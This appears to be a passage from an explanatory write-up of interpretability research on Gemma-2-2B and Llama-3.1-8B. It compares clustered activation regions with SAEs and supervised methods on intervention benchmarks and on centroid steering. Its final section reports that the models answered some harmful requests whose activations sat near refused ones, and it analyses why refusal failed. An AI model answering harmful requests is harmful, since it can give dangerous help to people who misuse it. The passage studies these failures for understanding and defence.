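| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
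| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last two columns show results for supervised methods. The coordinate mask learns which coordinates to swap, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. The mixture beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and the coordinate mask on five, but DAS beat the mixture on six.

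The mixtures also had some advantage because Shafran and colleagues fitted small ones to the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The mixtures learned their regions without labels, but the researchers used labels to choose which parts to swap, as they did for the SAEs.

Repeating the test on Gemma with only the centroids barely changed the scores for places, which were 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Accuracy for answer position fell from 80% to 39%, no better than the 36% to 47% that the full mixture scored in the first 17 layers, before its score jumped to 80%. Knowing an activation's region was therefore almost useless for controlling the answer position. An analyst who recorded only each activation's cluster would have missed information about answer position that the model clearly uses.

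A single factor analyser, which has no regions, did just as well as the mixture on the place tasks, so those results don't show that the model divides places into separate regions. On answer position, the single analyser reached only about 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues interpret as a sign that harder tasks need local regions. But it had at most 50 directions, while the mixture had thousands across its regions. PCA and DAS also use one set of directions for all inputs, and both scored far above 35%. A shortage of directions could therefore explain the single analyser's low score.

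### Steering towards a centroid

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether moving activations towards a centroid would make a model write about the region's theme. They gave the model the opening "I think that", tried 15 strengths and generated eight continuations at each. A judge model rated how well each continuation matched the theme and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, and kept the strength with the best combined score.

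Centroids worked better than SAE latents in most settings. They roughly doubled the median score in Gemma-2-2B and raised it by about a third in one of the two Llama-3.1-8B layers, but not in the other. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Centroids also beat the difference of means in most settings, but ReFT-r1, a supervised method, and naming the concept in the prompt both did better than any unsupervised method.

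The comparison with SAEs depends partly on how the themes are described, because the judge compared the output for each latent with its automatic description. These descriptions are often poor, so a latent could steer the model consistently and still score badly. Centroid steering also produced less fluent text, with average ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAE latents.

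The results also depended on how the researchers used the centroid. In a test on one Gemma layer, moving the activation towards the centroid gave an average score of 0.24, while adding a multiple of the centroid to the activation gave 0.12. A likely reason is that a centroid includes the large component that all activations share. Adding the centroid increases that component beyond its normal size, but moving towards the centroid does not.

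### Harmful requests that models answered

Even without any intervention, a model's response to a request can also differ from what the request's group would suggest. In Rumbelow's data, nearly all the harmful requests, including those that the tuned models answered, fell in regions that contained no harmless ones. Llama answered 68 requests that Gemma refused, and all 68 were in Llama regions that contained only harmful requests.

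Almost every harmful request was in such a region, so membership could hardly have distinguished the answered requests from the refused ones. The individual regions are more informative, since Llama refused every request in 52 of its 91 harmful regions, and Gemma did so in 23 of its 37. The other regions had about two answered requests each, far fewer than the total number of requests in an average harmful region. Many of the answered requests were therefore close to requests that the model refused.

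In these failures, the region a request fell in did not determine the model's response. Rumbelow concludes that the failures happen after the model has represented the request as harmful, and cites supervised research that found separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. But if the regions partly reflect the style of the benchmark requests, a request could fall in one without the model recognising the harm.
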